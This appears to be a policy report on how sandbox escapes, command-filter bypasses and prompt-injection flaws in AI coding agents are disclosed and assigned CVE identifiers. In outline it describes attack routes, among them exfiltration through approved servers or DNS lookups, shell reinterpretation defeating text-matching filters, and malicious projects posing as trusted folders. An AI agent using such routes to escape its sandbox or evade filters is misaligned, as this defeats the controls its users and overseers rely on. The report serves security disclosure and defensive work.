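Cohen and colleagues mark the Docker finding as a single fixed issue and link to one GitHub advisory, but Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* reports that vendors responded differently. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and could take the agent beyond its workspace. It paid for the report but classed it as informational and declined to request a CVE ID, because it considered the problem dependent on how the user had configured Codex. For Gemini CLI, Google replied that its documentation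 already covered the behaviour. By elimination, the linked advisory is probably Cursor's.

Press coverage simplified this. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* opens by stating that three vendors had patched their products. But it also reports that Google, one of only three vendors it counts, lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings and did not patch them. Someone who read only the opening could have assumed that the Codex and Gemini CLI findings about Docker had been fixed too.

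Only one of the seven findings had a CVE ID when the series began, and GitHub had published that record five weeks earlier. Payment did not reliably indicate whether a finding would get a CVE ID. OpenAI paid for two reports, but one was waiting for an ID and the other would never get one. Google praised the quality of the Antigravity reports and accepted them as "other valid security vulnerabilities", but a company using Antigravity would have found no fixed version to install and no identifier to track.

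### The Vercel Sandbox and Claude Cowork findings

Developers use Vercel Sandbox to run code, including code written by AI agents, on Vercel's computers. Customers can restrict which network addresses the code may contact. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported that a rogue agent could get around this restriction. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains in general terms how an agent could use an approved server to pass information to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so its traffic looked normal.

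Vercel had no fix when AIR published. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to repair the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. It believed the flaw had existed for a long time.

Whether this is an enforcement failure depends on which part of Vercel's documentation a customer relies on. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* calls the network restriction "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration", that is, the theft of data by sending it out. Elsewhere Vercel cautions that a list of allowed domains controls the hostname a connection negotiates, but not which site on a shared server finally receives the request. That warning covers a related weakness, but not the possibility that an approved server might contact an outside one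 on the agent's behalf. A customer whose code needs no network can choose a stricter policy that blocks all outgoing traffic, which should close the route AIR described because that route requires at least one approved server.

Claude Code's network sandbox has also failed. In one case, a bug listed in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) left the network restriction unenforced when a policy named no allowed domains. Anthropic could fix that bug in a new version of a package, but Vercel may have to change how a hosted service handles traffic to other companies' servers.

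A second Vercel finding from the same month came through a bounty programme that the company had opened for its sandbox in August, with a pool of $1 million. The programme required a live demonstration and did not reward findings based only on reading code. On October 3 Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, had reported a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Yibelo said the flaw let him get from inside a virtual machine to full control of the computer hosting it. This would break the isolation itself, unlike most of Pillar's findings. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that by October 5 Vercel had released no CVE ID, affected Linux versions or details of a patch. Many other companies use KVM and also needed this information.

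Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. On July 26, 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that security experts had shown how it could escape its sandbox and reach files on a Mac. Anthropic responded with a partial mitigation. Users then need to know what the mitigation covers and which risks remain, which is hard to express in an advisory that sorts versions into affected and fixed.

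### A weakness that ten command filters share

The Codex CLI flaw affected one product, and OpenAI could fix it with one release. In mid-2026 the security company Adversa AI looked for similar weaknesses in 11 popular open-source agents that write code or operate a computer, and got past the command filters of 10 of them. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) summarises the survey, which Adversa named GuardFall.

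The cause is that two programs interpret the same text differently. A typical filter compares the command with a list of forbidden words or patterns. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, interprets the text before running it and may turn it into a different command from the one the filter approved. Some agents split the command into its parts before checking it, and these did better but still missed some types of attack.

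Adversa concluded that filters based on matching text are structurally unsound. Of the eleven agents it tested, only Continue, which evaluates a command in several stages, blocked every bypass. That is evidence that developers can build a much stronger filter, though the result covers only the attacks Adversa tried. Adding another forbidden pattern to any of the other ten would stop one example, but the filter would still rely on matching text.

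A finding of this sort fits badly into a system that gives one identifier to one vulnerability in a product. There are a few things a researcher could use:

- The name GuardFall covers the whole finding. It is useful for news stories and searches, but Adversa chose it, and a scanner cannot match it to an installed version.
- A number from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software error, can describe the class. The CVE record for Claude Code's worktree flaw includes three such numbers. They don't name products or fixes.
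- Each affected agent could receive its own CVE ID. The agents follow a common convention, but if each has its own filter code, each also needs its own repair. A CNA would have to accept every case separately under its rules.

A command-filter flaw can get its own CVE ID. OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026) describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-25723, which let attackers get around restrictions on writing files. It has the same score, 7.7, as the three Claude Code sandbox flaws.

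CVE IDs for these flaws also seem to be uncommon. Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026), a presentation at the Black Hat Asia security conference, includes a count of the command injection flaws that its researchers reported in various coding agents. Two of the four flaws in Claude Code received CVE IDs, but none of the eleven found across Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Amazon's Kiro and Microsoft's Copilot for VS Code did. The flaws were of the same general type, so differences in the vendors' policies probably explain part of the gap. Some of the eleven may also have been less serious, or may have received an ID later.

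The missing IDs make it misleading to compare products by their number of CVE records. Claude Code has the most records in that group, which makes it look like the least secure agent, but it is also the only one whose users could look up any of the researchers' findings by CVE ID.

### The dispute over where the limit lies

Before a coding agent starts work in an unfamiliar folder, it often asks the user whether to trust the files there. Vendors tend to treat what happens after a "yes" as the user's responsibility. Researchers reply that people install a sandbox because they can't check every file.

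Anthropic faced an early version of this problem in 2025. Claude Code's trust question had not made clear that answering "yes" allowed the program to execute files in the folder without asking again. According to Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, the company fixed this by rewording the warning. The program's behaviour stayed the same. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) dates the advisory to September 3, 2025 and shows no CVE ID for it.

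In Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, a malicious project could get around the trust question by passing itself off as a folder the user had already trusted. Vulners' *CVE-2026-40068 Claude Code arbitrary code execution* lists this as a vulnerability with its own CVE ID. There was little to dispute, because the user had made no decision about the malicious project.

Most cases fall somewhere between these two, and the vendors have reasonable arguments. Software projects are supposed to run code on a developer's computer, as build scripts do every day, and someone who trusts a malicious project may be harmed even without an AI agent. Cohen and colleagues accept that the features they exploited are a normal part of development. Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity findings because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection.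 OpenAI objected more narrowly to the Docker finding, saying that under its current permissions an agent can reach such a service only if the user's settings explicitly allow it. It also said that Pillar's test had network access switched on, which is not the default for local work.

The researchers reply to Google that developers open unfamiliar projects all the time, so an attack that depends on this is not especially difficult. They also argue that configuration files used to be safer because people wrote and reviewed them. In *The Hook Was Already in the Workspace*, Pillar proposes a different test for the sandbox's boundary, based on whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust a file enough to execute it. By that test, a file inside the project folder can be part of the boundary.

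The researchers' case is stronger for flaws in which the agent writes the dangerous file. The user approves the folder when she opens it, and the agent may add the file an hour later, so it is hard to see how her approval could cover it. Cursor's fix for the hook flaw supports this view. In the CVE record, the flaw is that the product ran the commands without "dedicated user approval", although the user may well have trusted the project as a whole. OpenAI's argument is stronger where someone must first turn on a permission whose label makes the consequence clear.

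Docker dealt with a similar question in December 2026. Docker Sandboxes, its product for isolating agents, lets users add kits made by third parties. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that a malicious update to a kit the user had already approved could send the user's API keys to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw, although it could have argued that the user had chosen to trust the kit's maker.

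Amazon resolved a dispute of this kind by changing its documentation. Its cloud service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, had a "Sandbox mode" that the documentation described as having no network access. The security company BeyondTrust found that the mode still allowed DNS lookups, the requests that turn domain names into addresses, and that these could carry data out. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* gives the timeline. BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. Amazon reproduced the problem and deployed a fix on November 1, then withdrew it. Amazon later told BeyondTrust that it would not permanently change the code, but would update the documentation to state that Sandbox mode permits DNS lookups and would recommend a different mode to customers who needed stricter isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings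 on March 16, 2026.

By the definition used here, Amazon's service had an enforcement failure until the documentation changed. The lookups still worked afterwards, but they no longer counted as a failure. The new text lets future customers choose the right mode, but a company that chose Sandbox mode based on the old description would not know to switch unless it noticed the change or someone told it.

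## Deciding whether a flaw should get a CVE number

Individual CNAs make decisions such as OpenAI's refusal to request a CVE ID for Pillar Security's Docker finding. They follow common rules that leave them a lot of freedom.

The current version of the rules, 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026. In it, the CVE Program distinguishes between what a CNA must, should and may do. Most of the provisions about vulnerabilities are recommendations, including the central one, that a CNA should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and someone has published the flaw or probably will. A CNA that declines once has therefore not necessarily broken a rule. Serious or repeated failures lead to a review, and the program's board can revoke an organisation's CNA status.

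### What counts as a vulnerability

The first half of the definition describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading data, altering it or stopping a system from working. The second half covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the halves, so it is unclear whether a flaw that meets only the second qualifies. It probably does, because the program elsewhere lists a violation of security policy as one kind of security impact.

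Whether a flaw in a safety tool qualifies depends heavily on the second half of the CVE definition, which covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy." An enforcement failure may do no damage by itself, but it lets an agent break a limit set in the documentation. The word "implicit" extends this to unwritten limits. For example, after Amazon changed the documentation for Bedrock AgentCore, a researcher could still have argued that the name "Sandbox mode" implied a closed network, and a CNA would have had to judge how much users could infer from the name.

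In version 4.2.0, the program clarified the provision that matters most for content filters. A CNA should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The provision would also apply outside AI, for example to an antivirus scanner that fails to recognise a new virus.

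Version 4.2.0 also has more guidance on default settings. A CNA should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, especially if it causes surprising behaviour that the documentation barely explains. The CNA may decide otherwise when the default is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic documents that Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when its sandbox cannot start, so a CNA could reasonably decline to assign an ID for that default, but would not have to.

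CNAs can also choose whether to assign a CVE ID to a legitimate product that someone has modified to be malicious, though ordinary malware never qualifies. GitHub assigned one to version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, but another CNA could have declined.

If a CNA makes a good-faith effort and still can't decide, it should assign an ID so that people can discuss the problem under one name. This favours researchers, but only when the CNA admits that the case is close.

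### Who decides, and what a researcher can do about a refusal

The company that made a product often gets the first chance to assign an ID. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company may not want another public record of its own flaws. Kapko (2026), in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, raised the question of trust when a maker of surveillance cameras and licence plate readers became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Independent organisations can also have narrow scopes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that is studying gaps in the CVE system for AI agents, has become a CNA, but SecurityBrief US reports that its initial scope covers only its own software tools.

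The rules partly offset the conflict. If a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. No matching provision tells them to accept a supplier's denial. What a researcher can do about a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

- **The flaw is private, and the CNA finds no vulnerability.** The researcher has to dispute the decision, first by trying to settle it with the CNA and then through the program's formal procedure.
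- **The flaw is private, and the CNA accepts that it is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an ID.** A researcher whose own organisation is a CNA with a suitable scope can assign one. Anyone else can ask a CNA of last resort, which has a broader scope than most. Since version 4.2.0 neither step requires a dispute.
- **The flaw is public, and the CNA refuses, has announced in advance that it will not assign an ID, or fails to answer within 72 hours.** A root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must then decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the root must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

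Only the route for public flaws has a firm deadline, which gives researchers an awkward incentive to publish before the vendor has a fix. A researcher who publishes can get a decision from a third party within days, while one who keeps quiet until the flaw is fixed may have to argue with the vendor over whether a vulnerability exists. For example, once Pillar had published the Codex Docker finding, it could have taken OpenAI's refusal to a root.

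Some vendors accept reports only under terms that limit what the researcher may publish. A rule new in version 4.2.0 requires a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that would obstruct assigning the ID or publishing the record. A CNA that offers no such method gives up its right to decide first, and the researcher can go to another CNA.

The CVE Program can mark a record as "disputed" and add an explanation, and some records stay that way permanently. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe an October 2025 discussion of these lasting disputes. One suggestion was to let a group with several perspectives make a final decision. Other board members preferred to show both sides in the record and let users decide how to respond. Even an unresolved record has some value to a company that relies on the product, because a scanner can match the record to an installed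 version.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and flaws in hosted services

Hosted services can have CVE records. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA must not refuse an ID solely because of the type of technology involved, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence. The program also requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on records that concern only products running entirely on the provider's servers.

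Flaws that a provider fixes on its own servers may not get a CVE ID. The CVE Program recommends publishing a vulnerability and assigning an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. A provider that has already repaired its servers can often say that customers don't need to do anything. A flaw that is never made public also doesn't meet the usual conditions for an ID.

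Under a policy dated November 20, 2025, OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve (OpenAI, 2025). It generally does not reserve IDs for server-side issues. A flaw must be exploitable and important to qualify, and OpenAI excludes misconfigurations, informational findings and "defense-in-depth fixes", which are improvements to a secondary layer of protection. The policy applies to reports from outside the company, so it does not commit OpenAI to publishing what its own security staff find.

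OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations. The company classes them as AI model safety problems and asks people to report them through separate channels.

The policy helps explain how OpenAI treated Pillar's two reports about Codex. The faulty command filter was part of a program that users install, and OpenAI considered it serious enough for a high-severity bounty, so it should qualify for a CVE number. OpenAI classed the Docker finding as informational and blamed the user's configuration, which puts it in two of the excluded groups. The CNA rules partly support OpenAI here, because under them a CNA should not treat the result as a vulnerability when an authorised user changes a default setting in a well-documented way.

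OpenAI's exclusion of server-side issues is harder to reconcile with the rules, because it comes close to deciding by type of technology. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion applies only "generally", and that flaws on its own servers seldom require anyone else to act. But OpenAI says in advance that it will usually not assign CVE IDs for these flaws, so a researcher who has published one could arguably ask a root for an ID directly.

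Microsoft, by contrast, announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVE IDs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install or change. A year later it published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Copilot disclose information. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to do anything.

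A similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not have received a CVE ID. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, Keller mentions seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might use to leak personal data, and places them among the prompt injection cases that typically get no ID. The difference seems to come from the two companies' policies as much as from the flaws.

Amazon also published a record of this kind on November 25, 2026, when it issued CVE-2026-136267 for Kiro Web, a hosted version of its coding agent. The flaw could let an attacker run commands in a customer's hosted development environment. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, which gives the dates the service was vulnerable (May 18 to October 30, 2026) instead of version numbers. Amazon's notice ends with "No customer action is required."

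That is true of the repair, but customers may still want to review what happened in their environments between those dates, and without the record they would not know which months to check. The record also shows that this kind of entry is still unfamiliar. Kiro Web appears to exist only as a hosted service, yet the record lacks the tag that the CVE Program requires for such products.

### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

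A content filter is usually a trained model, and NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that in almost all cases a model can't have a vulnerability. A model is a file of numerical weights that other software loads and runs. NVIDIA says the vulnerabilities are in that other software, for example in how it manages sessions or opens model files.

NVIDIA compares a jailbroken model to a database hit by SQL injection, an attack in which someone sends a website text that the website passes to its database as a command. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website, which should have checked the text first. In the same way, a model that responds badly to a jailbreak is doing what it was trained to do, and the application around it should have controlled access or detected the attack.

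NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model deserves a CVE ID:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and repair it?

For most attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both questions. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or mislead it, so giving every model a separate ID would only repeat that models have these weaknesses. The exception is a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned model is a specific file that users can identify and replace, so a CVE ID may make sense, although NVIDIA thinks supply chain checks would often handle the problem better.

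The CVE Program's working group on AI has reached a similar view, though not easily. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of the group's members about which cases should receive IDs. By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI in them. It told the board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, and fewer in the models themselves. Keller reports another of the group's early conclusions, that prompt injections that merely evade detection generally should not get an ID, while those that lead to a familiar security problem, such as the exposure of personal data, can.

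NVIDIA's argument works well for general-purpose models but less well for safety classifiers. A jailbroken chatbot can still perform its main function of producing useful text. But a classifier such as Prompt Guard is mainly meant to recognise attacks, so it fails at that function when it misses one, and the answer to NVIDIA's first question could be yes. A yes to the second is harder to justify, because other classifiers often miss similar attacks. Still, Meta did release a replacement for Prompt Guard that users could install, and a CVE entry could have directed them to it.

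NVIDIA also relies on a narrow version of the CVE definition. It describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This version omits the part about security policies, even though much of what a safety tool does is enforce policies.

For flaws in code, though, the argument supports more disclosure than NVIDIA has provided. Its NeMo Guardrails framework treated unreadable verdicts from a safety model as approval. By NVIDIA's reasoning, a flaw in the framework should get a CVE ID. The company described the fix in its release notes.

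### The case for wider coverage

Most companies track vulnerabilities with software that relies on identifiers. Keller's main argument is that a flaw without one is easy to miss. Scanners have no entry to check for, and security teams have to piece together findings from blogs and individual advisories. Different researchers may give the same problem different names, so a team may count it twice or fail to connect two reports. Without an agreed entry, it is also hard to set a deadline for repairs. Zafran sells tools for managing this kind of risk, but the NeMo Guardrails fixes show that the problem is real.

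Buyers who compare guardrail products by their CVE records may also penalise the more open vendor, as with the coding agents. Wider CVE coverage would make the comparison fairer if vendors applied it consistently.

Critics worry that more records would overwhelm the people who have to read them. NVIDIA argues that IDs for model behaviour would add noise. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch that helps oversee the CVE Program, warned at a conference in August 2026 that "not all vulnerabilities matter at the same level". Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that she worried more about whether organisations could identify the urgent flaws than about whether the program could handle the numbers.

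However, a CVE ID only identifies a flaw. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, the security researcher Jerry Gamblin argued that growth in the catalogue does not by itself make vulnerabilities unmanageable. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first (notes on both talks in CVE Program, 2026). On this view, companies can deal with a large catalogue by setting better priorities, and leaving flaws out only hides information they might need.

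A more difficult objection is that filter misses have no clear unit to count. A classifier may miss thousands of differently worded requests for one underlying reason, or for many. The CVE Program wants one record per vulnerability. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that participants at the August 5 meeting objected to a CNA for grouping several vulnerabilities in one record, because security tools need to identify each one individually. A separate record for every missed sentence would be useless, but a single record for "misses some harmful requests" would apply to every version of every filter and could never be closed.

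Keller does not insist on a CVE ID for every flaw. He advises companies to keep their own lists of AI weaknesses and to expect that vendors will never patch some of them. Other public identifiers and report formats could cover some of the flaws that have no CVE ID.

### What the category CWE-1427 covers

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has had a category for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since version 4.16. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from other people's text. The CWE classifies it as a kind of command injection, a much older type of flaw in which a program runs data as a command.

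The category describes the application that assembled the prompt, not a content filter that failed to spot the injection. According to its guidance, another category may fit better if the main problem is a jailbreak, or if the prompt came from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted. The second condition applies to many attacks on coding agents, including the customer's bug report with hidden instructions.

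By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. They include Amazon's Kiro Web record and several quite different flaws:

- CVE-2026-78379 concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of add-ons for building agents. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that an attacker might run code by getting around a step that required a person's consent. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. It is an enforcement failure with an ordinary CVE ID and an ordinary patch.
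- CVE-2026-126767 concerns REMS, a product from the company OpsTree. A logged-in user could make its chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned the ID and scored the flaw 5.3. Another CNA might have treated the same behaviour as a normal limitation of language models.
- CVE-2026-124158 concerns IBM's operating system IBM i, and its description has nothing to do with prompts or AI. IBM probably chose the wrong category.

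A company therefore can't measure its exposure to prompt injection by counting the records in this category. Some relevant flaws are in another category, some have no CVE ID, and at least one record in the category doesn't belong there. AI flaws in general are also hard to count. To study those in the CVE list from 2021 to 2025, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to sort the records into types.

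### Five flaws under the rules

The table shows how five typical flaws would be treated under the current rules, under the narrow view that CVE IDs belong to frameworks and applications, and under the view that coverage should be wider.

| Flaw | Current CNA rules | Narrow view | Wider coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A guardrail library lets an attacker run code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox ignores its list of allowed addresses | Yes for installed software; usually yes for a hosted service | Yes | Yes |
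| A command filter misreads commands | Depends on what the filter promises and why it failed | Yes, if the fault is in code | Yes |
| A content filter misses a rephrased request | Normally no | No | A public identifier, but perhaps not a CVE ID |
| A content filter was never switched on | Depends on who left it off and what the documentation said | Yes, if the application is at fault | Yes, if the vendor is at fault |

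**The code-execution bug** is the easy case for assigning a CVE number, because it harms the computer that runs the library, it affects particular versions, and the maintainers can fix it. CVE-2024-45858 in Guardrails AI was one such flaw. The library's role as a safety tool doesn't affect the decision, and OpenAI's policy would lead to the same answer for software that OpenAI distributes.

**A sandbox that ignores its allowlist** violates an explicit security policy, because the user wrote the list and the documentation said the sandbox would enforce it. The flaw in Claude Code's network restriction therefore qualified for a CVE ID, CVE-2025-66479. The same definition applies to a hosted sandbox, and where the server is should not decide the matter, but the CNA has to judge whether customers face significant harm or need to assess their risk. Customers usually would if an agent could have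 sent their data elsewhere, though OpenAI would still generally decline to assign an ID. The CNA also has to use judgement when the vendor and researcher disagree about what the list was supposed to block, as they might in the Vercel case.

**The command filter that misreads commands** is the hardest to classify. A vendor could argue that the filter is an inherently imperfect form of detection, so bypassing it would not normally count as a vulnerability. Anthropic's statement that a rule on a shell command "isn't a security boundary" would support that argument. A researcher could invoke either exception. If one coding mistake makes the filter misread a certain command, the implementation has a specific vulnerability. CVE-2026-25723 in Claude Code shows that such a flaw can get an ID.

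Under the other exception, a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" can qualify for a CVE ID. Adversa AI concluded that filters which only match text are structurally unsound, so a vendor with such a filter could have a weaker case against a CVE ID than one whose filter merely has gaps. Under the rules for counting IDs, if a CNA accepts that the ten agents in Adversa's survey are vulnerable, each should get its own ID unless the CNA knows that they share the faulty code.

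**A request that a filter misses** normally gets no CVE ID, because classifiers are imperfect by design. OpenAI's policy and NVIDIA's argument are consistent with this. The exceptions still apply, but the CVE Program gives no error rate above which a filter counts as fundamentally ineffective. Few people would call Claude Code's auto mode classifier fundamentally ineffective for missing 7% of Apollo Research's attacks. A 70% miss rate would be a less clear case, and a CNA would also have to consider how representative the test was.

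Whether a filter bypass should get a CVE number depends partly on why the request got through. If the classifier labeled the text harmless, it made an ordinary mistake. If it correctly flagged the text but a bug in the surrounding code discarded the result, the implementation has a specific vulnerability. The user sees the same harmful output in both cases. If a missed prompt injection leads to a leak of private data, the application that leaked the data could get a CVE number even though the filter would not.

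**The filter that was never switched on** can be four different problems:

- A customer switched it off, and the documentation explained the consequences. This should not get an ID.
- The product ships with the filter off, and the documentation makes that clear. A CNA may decline.
- The product ships with the filter off, and a reasonable customer would expect it to be on. This should get an ID.
- The product reports that the filter is on, but it isn't running. This violates the documented policy and should also get an ID.

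The provider of a hosted service may forget to turn on a filter for one group of servers. The provider can fix this by changing one setting, and OpenAI's policy excludes both server-side issues and misconfigurations. Under the CVE rules, a CNA could still decide that customers need to assess the risk from the unprotected period. It would have to weigh how long the filter was off and what customers had been told to expect.

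The answers for the code-execution bug and the installed sandbox follow almost directly from the rules. The answer for the missed request usually does too, as long as someone has established that the classifier itself made the mistake. In the other cases, a CNA has to interpret documentation, often its own company's.

### The pilot for frontier AI companies

In the summer of 2026 the CVE Program announced a pilot under which selected AI companies can become CNAs. The pilot covers vulnerabilities that the companies' models find, mostly in other people's software, rather than flaws in the AI systems themselves.

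The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* explains that AI companies may discover vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers than the existing process can absorb. By November 2, for example, Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities had produced 37,966 candidate findings (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those as valid. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of which might still be false positives, and had patched 629.

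The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have people validate the findings. They should also propose a fix where that is feasible. They have to notify the maker of the software before publishing, and they may assign a CVE ID only within strict limits:

- If the maker is itself a CNA, the AI company must leave the assignment to the maker.
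- If the maker's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must first try to work with that CNA.
- If the maker is not a CNA, the AI company must explain that the maker can choose any CNA. It can assign an ID itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

The document confusingly describes the pilot as focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications" that people widely use. This could mean flaws in the labs' own products, but the limits on assignment would then make little sense, since they mainly concern dealing with other suppliers. Cerkovnik also described the pilot as covering vulnerabilities that companies find through research with their own models.

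The pilot could still happen to cover a flaw in a safety tool. If an AI company's model found a code-execution bug in a guardrail library whose maintainers were not a CNA, the company could assign a CVE ID after 72 hours. But it could not assign one for a flaw in Codex, because OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. The pilot also does not make jailbreaks or filter misses eligible. Participants must still follow the ordinary rules, and the board confirmed in August that the pilot does not change them.

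The pilot sets a stricter standard on one point. Any vulnerability that a participant discloses publicly and meets the CVE Program's criteria should get an ID, whatever its severity. OpenAI's policy for its own products limits IDs to important issues. If OpenAI joined the pilot, it could end up publishing records for minor flaws in a small developer's library while leaving out flaws of similar severity in Codex.

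The CVE Program has not settled who should receive credit when an AI finds a flaw or how to handle duplicate discoveries. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board discussed both questions on August 19 and decided to set up a small group to review them and recommend any changes.

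## Reporting a flaw: the available routes and their terms

Software bugs in safety tools are usually straightforward to report, because many makers have a private reporting form or a security programme. Jailbreaks are harder to report, because large AI companies generally exclude them from their security programmes, and the bounties that do pay for them often require the researcher to keep quiet afterwards.

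### Which route fits which flaw

The place to report a bug in an open-source guardrail library is the project's private advisory form, if it has one. Some projects have no form or are slow to answer. HiddenLayer, for example, waited eight days in 2024 before Guardrails AI gave it an address for its report. A researcher who can't reach the maintainers can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates disclosure between researchers and vendors. Longpre and colleagues list CERT/CC among the bodies that take reports about any company's product, and it accepts anonymous reports.

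A flaw in a commercial coding agent, including its sandbox or command filter, should go to the vendor's security programme. OpenAI runs its programme on Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne, both of which receive security reports for many companies. Old links may lead to an earlier disclosure programme on HackerOne that Anthropic has closed. Anthropic now sends reporters to its public bounty.

The right route for reporting a content filter flaw depends on why the harmful text got through. A bug in the code around the classifier belongs in the security programme, but the programme will probably reject a report that the classifier itself mislabelled the text.

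| What the researcher has found | First route | Another option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bug or enforcement failure in an open-source tool | The project's private advisory form | CERT/CC |
| A bug or enforcement failure in a commercial agent | The vendor's security programme | CERT/CC |
| A prompt injection that takes over an OpenAI agent | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI's security bounty |
| A universal jailbreak for biological harm in Claude | Anthropic's model safety bounty | Anthropic's public form |
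| A jailbreak for cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | An email to Anthropic |
| A jailbreak of a Google or SpaceXAI model | Google's in-product feedback, or SpaceXAI's safety address | FLARE-AI |
| A flaw in several companies' products | A separate report to each company | CERT/CC or FLARE-AI |

### The terms of the security programmes

Under the May 7, 2026 terms of its public security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. Researchers must supply a working demonstration and may not tell anyone else about the flaw without Anthropic's written permission, but they may report similar flaws to other companies. OpenAI's terms are similar. It aims to reply within three business days, asks researchers not to share details while it works on a fix, and then agrees on a publication date with them. It credits the finder on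 request.

Neither company's terms set a date after which the researcher can publish regardless. In July 2024, the rules on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page told researchers to wait for permission, which OpenAI aimed to give within 90 days of receiving the report. OpenAI's November 2025 policy contains no such figure. OpenAI refers researchers to the bounty page for detailed rules, so they can check there for a time limit before submitting a report.

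Anthropic sets a stricter timetable for flaws it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that Anthropic was cutting its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The policy does not generally cover reports sent to Anthropic. The maintainers of a guardrail library could therefore have 30 days before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw in their code, while someone who reports an equally serious flaw in Claude Code has no fixed date to rely on.

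Rewards at the two companies vary widely with the finding. OpenAI raised its top reward, for exceptional critical findings, to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. A report like BeyondTrust's, which led Amazon to rewrite its description of "Sandbox mode", would fall into this category at Anthropic.

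Anthropic's terms limit two kinds of report about Claude Code. The company is working on a general fix for ways around the program's permission prompts, and it will probably close new reports of this kind as duplicates if the fix will cover them. It also doesn't treat one common pattern as a vulnerability: when a user turns on automatic acceptance of edits, the agent can change any file in the working folder, and other software may later execute that file. Anthropic holds the user responsible in this case. Four of Pillar Security's seven findings about other companies' products follow the same pattern, so a researcher who finds it in Claude Code should check whether the attack still works with automatic acceptance turned off.

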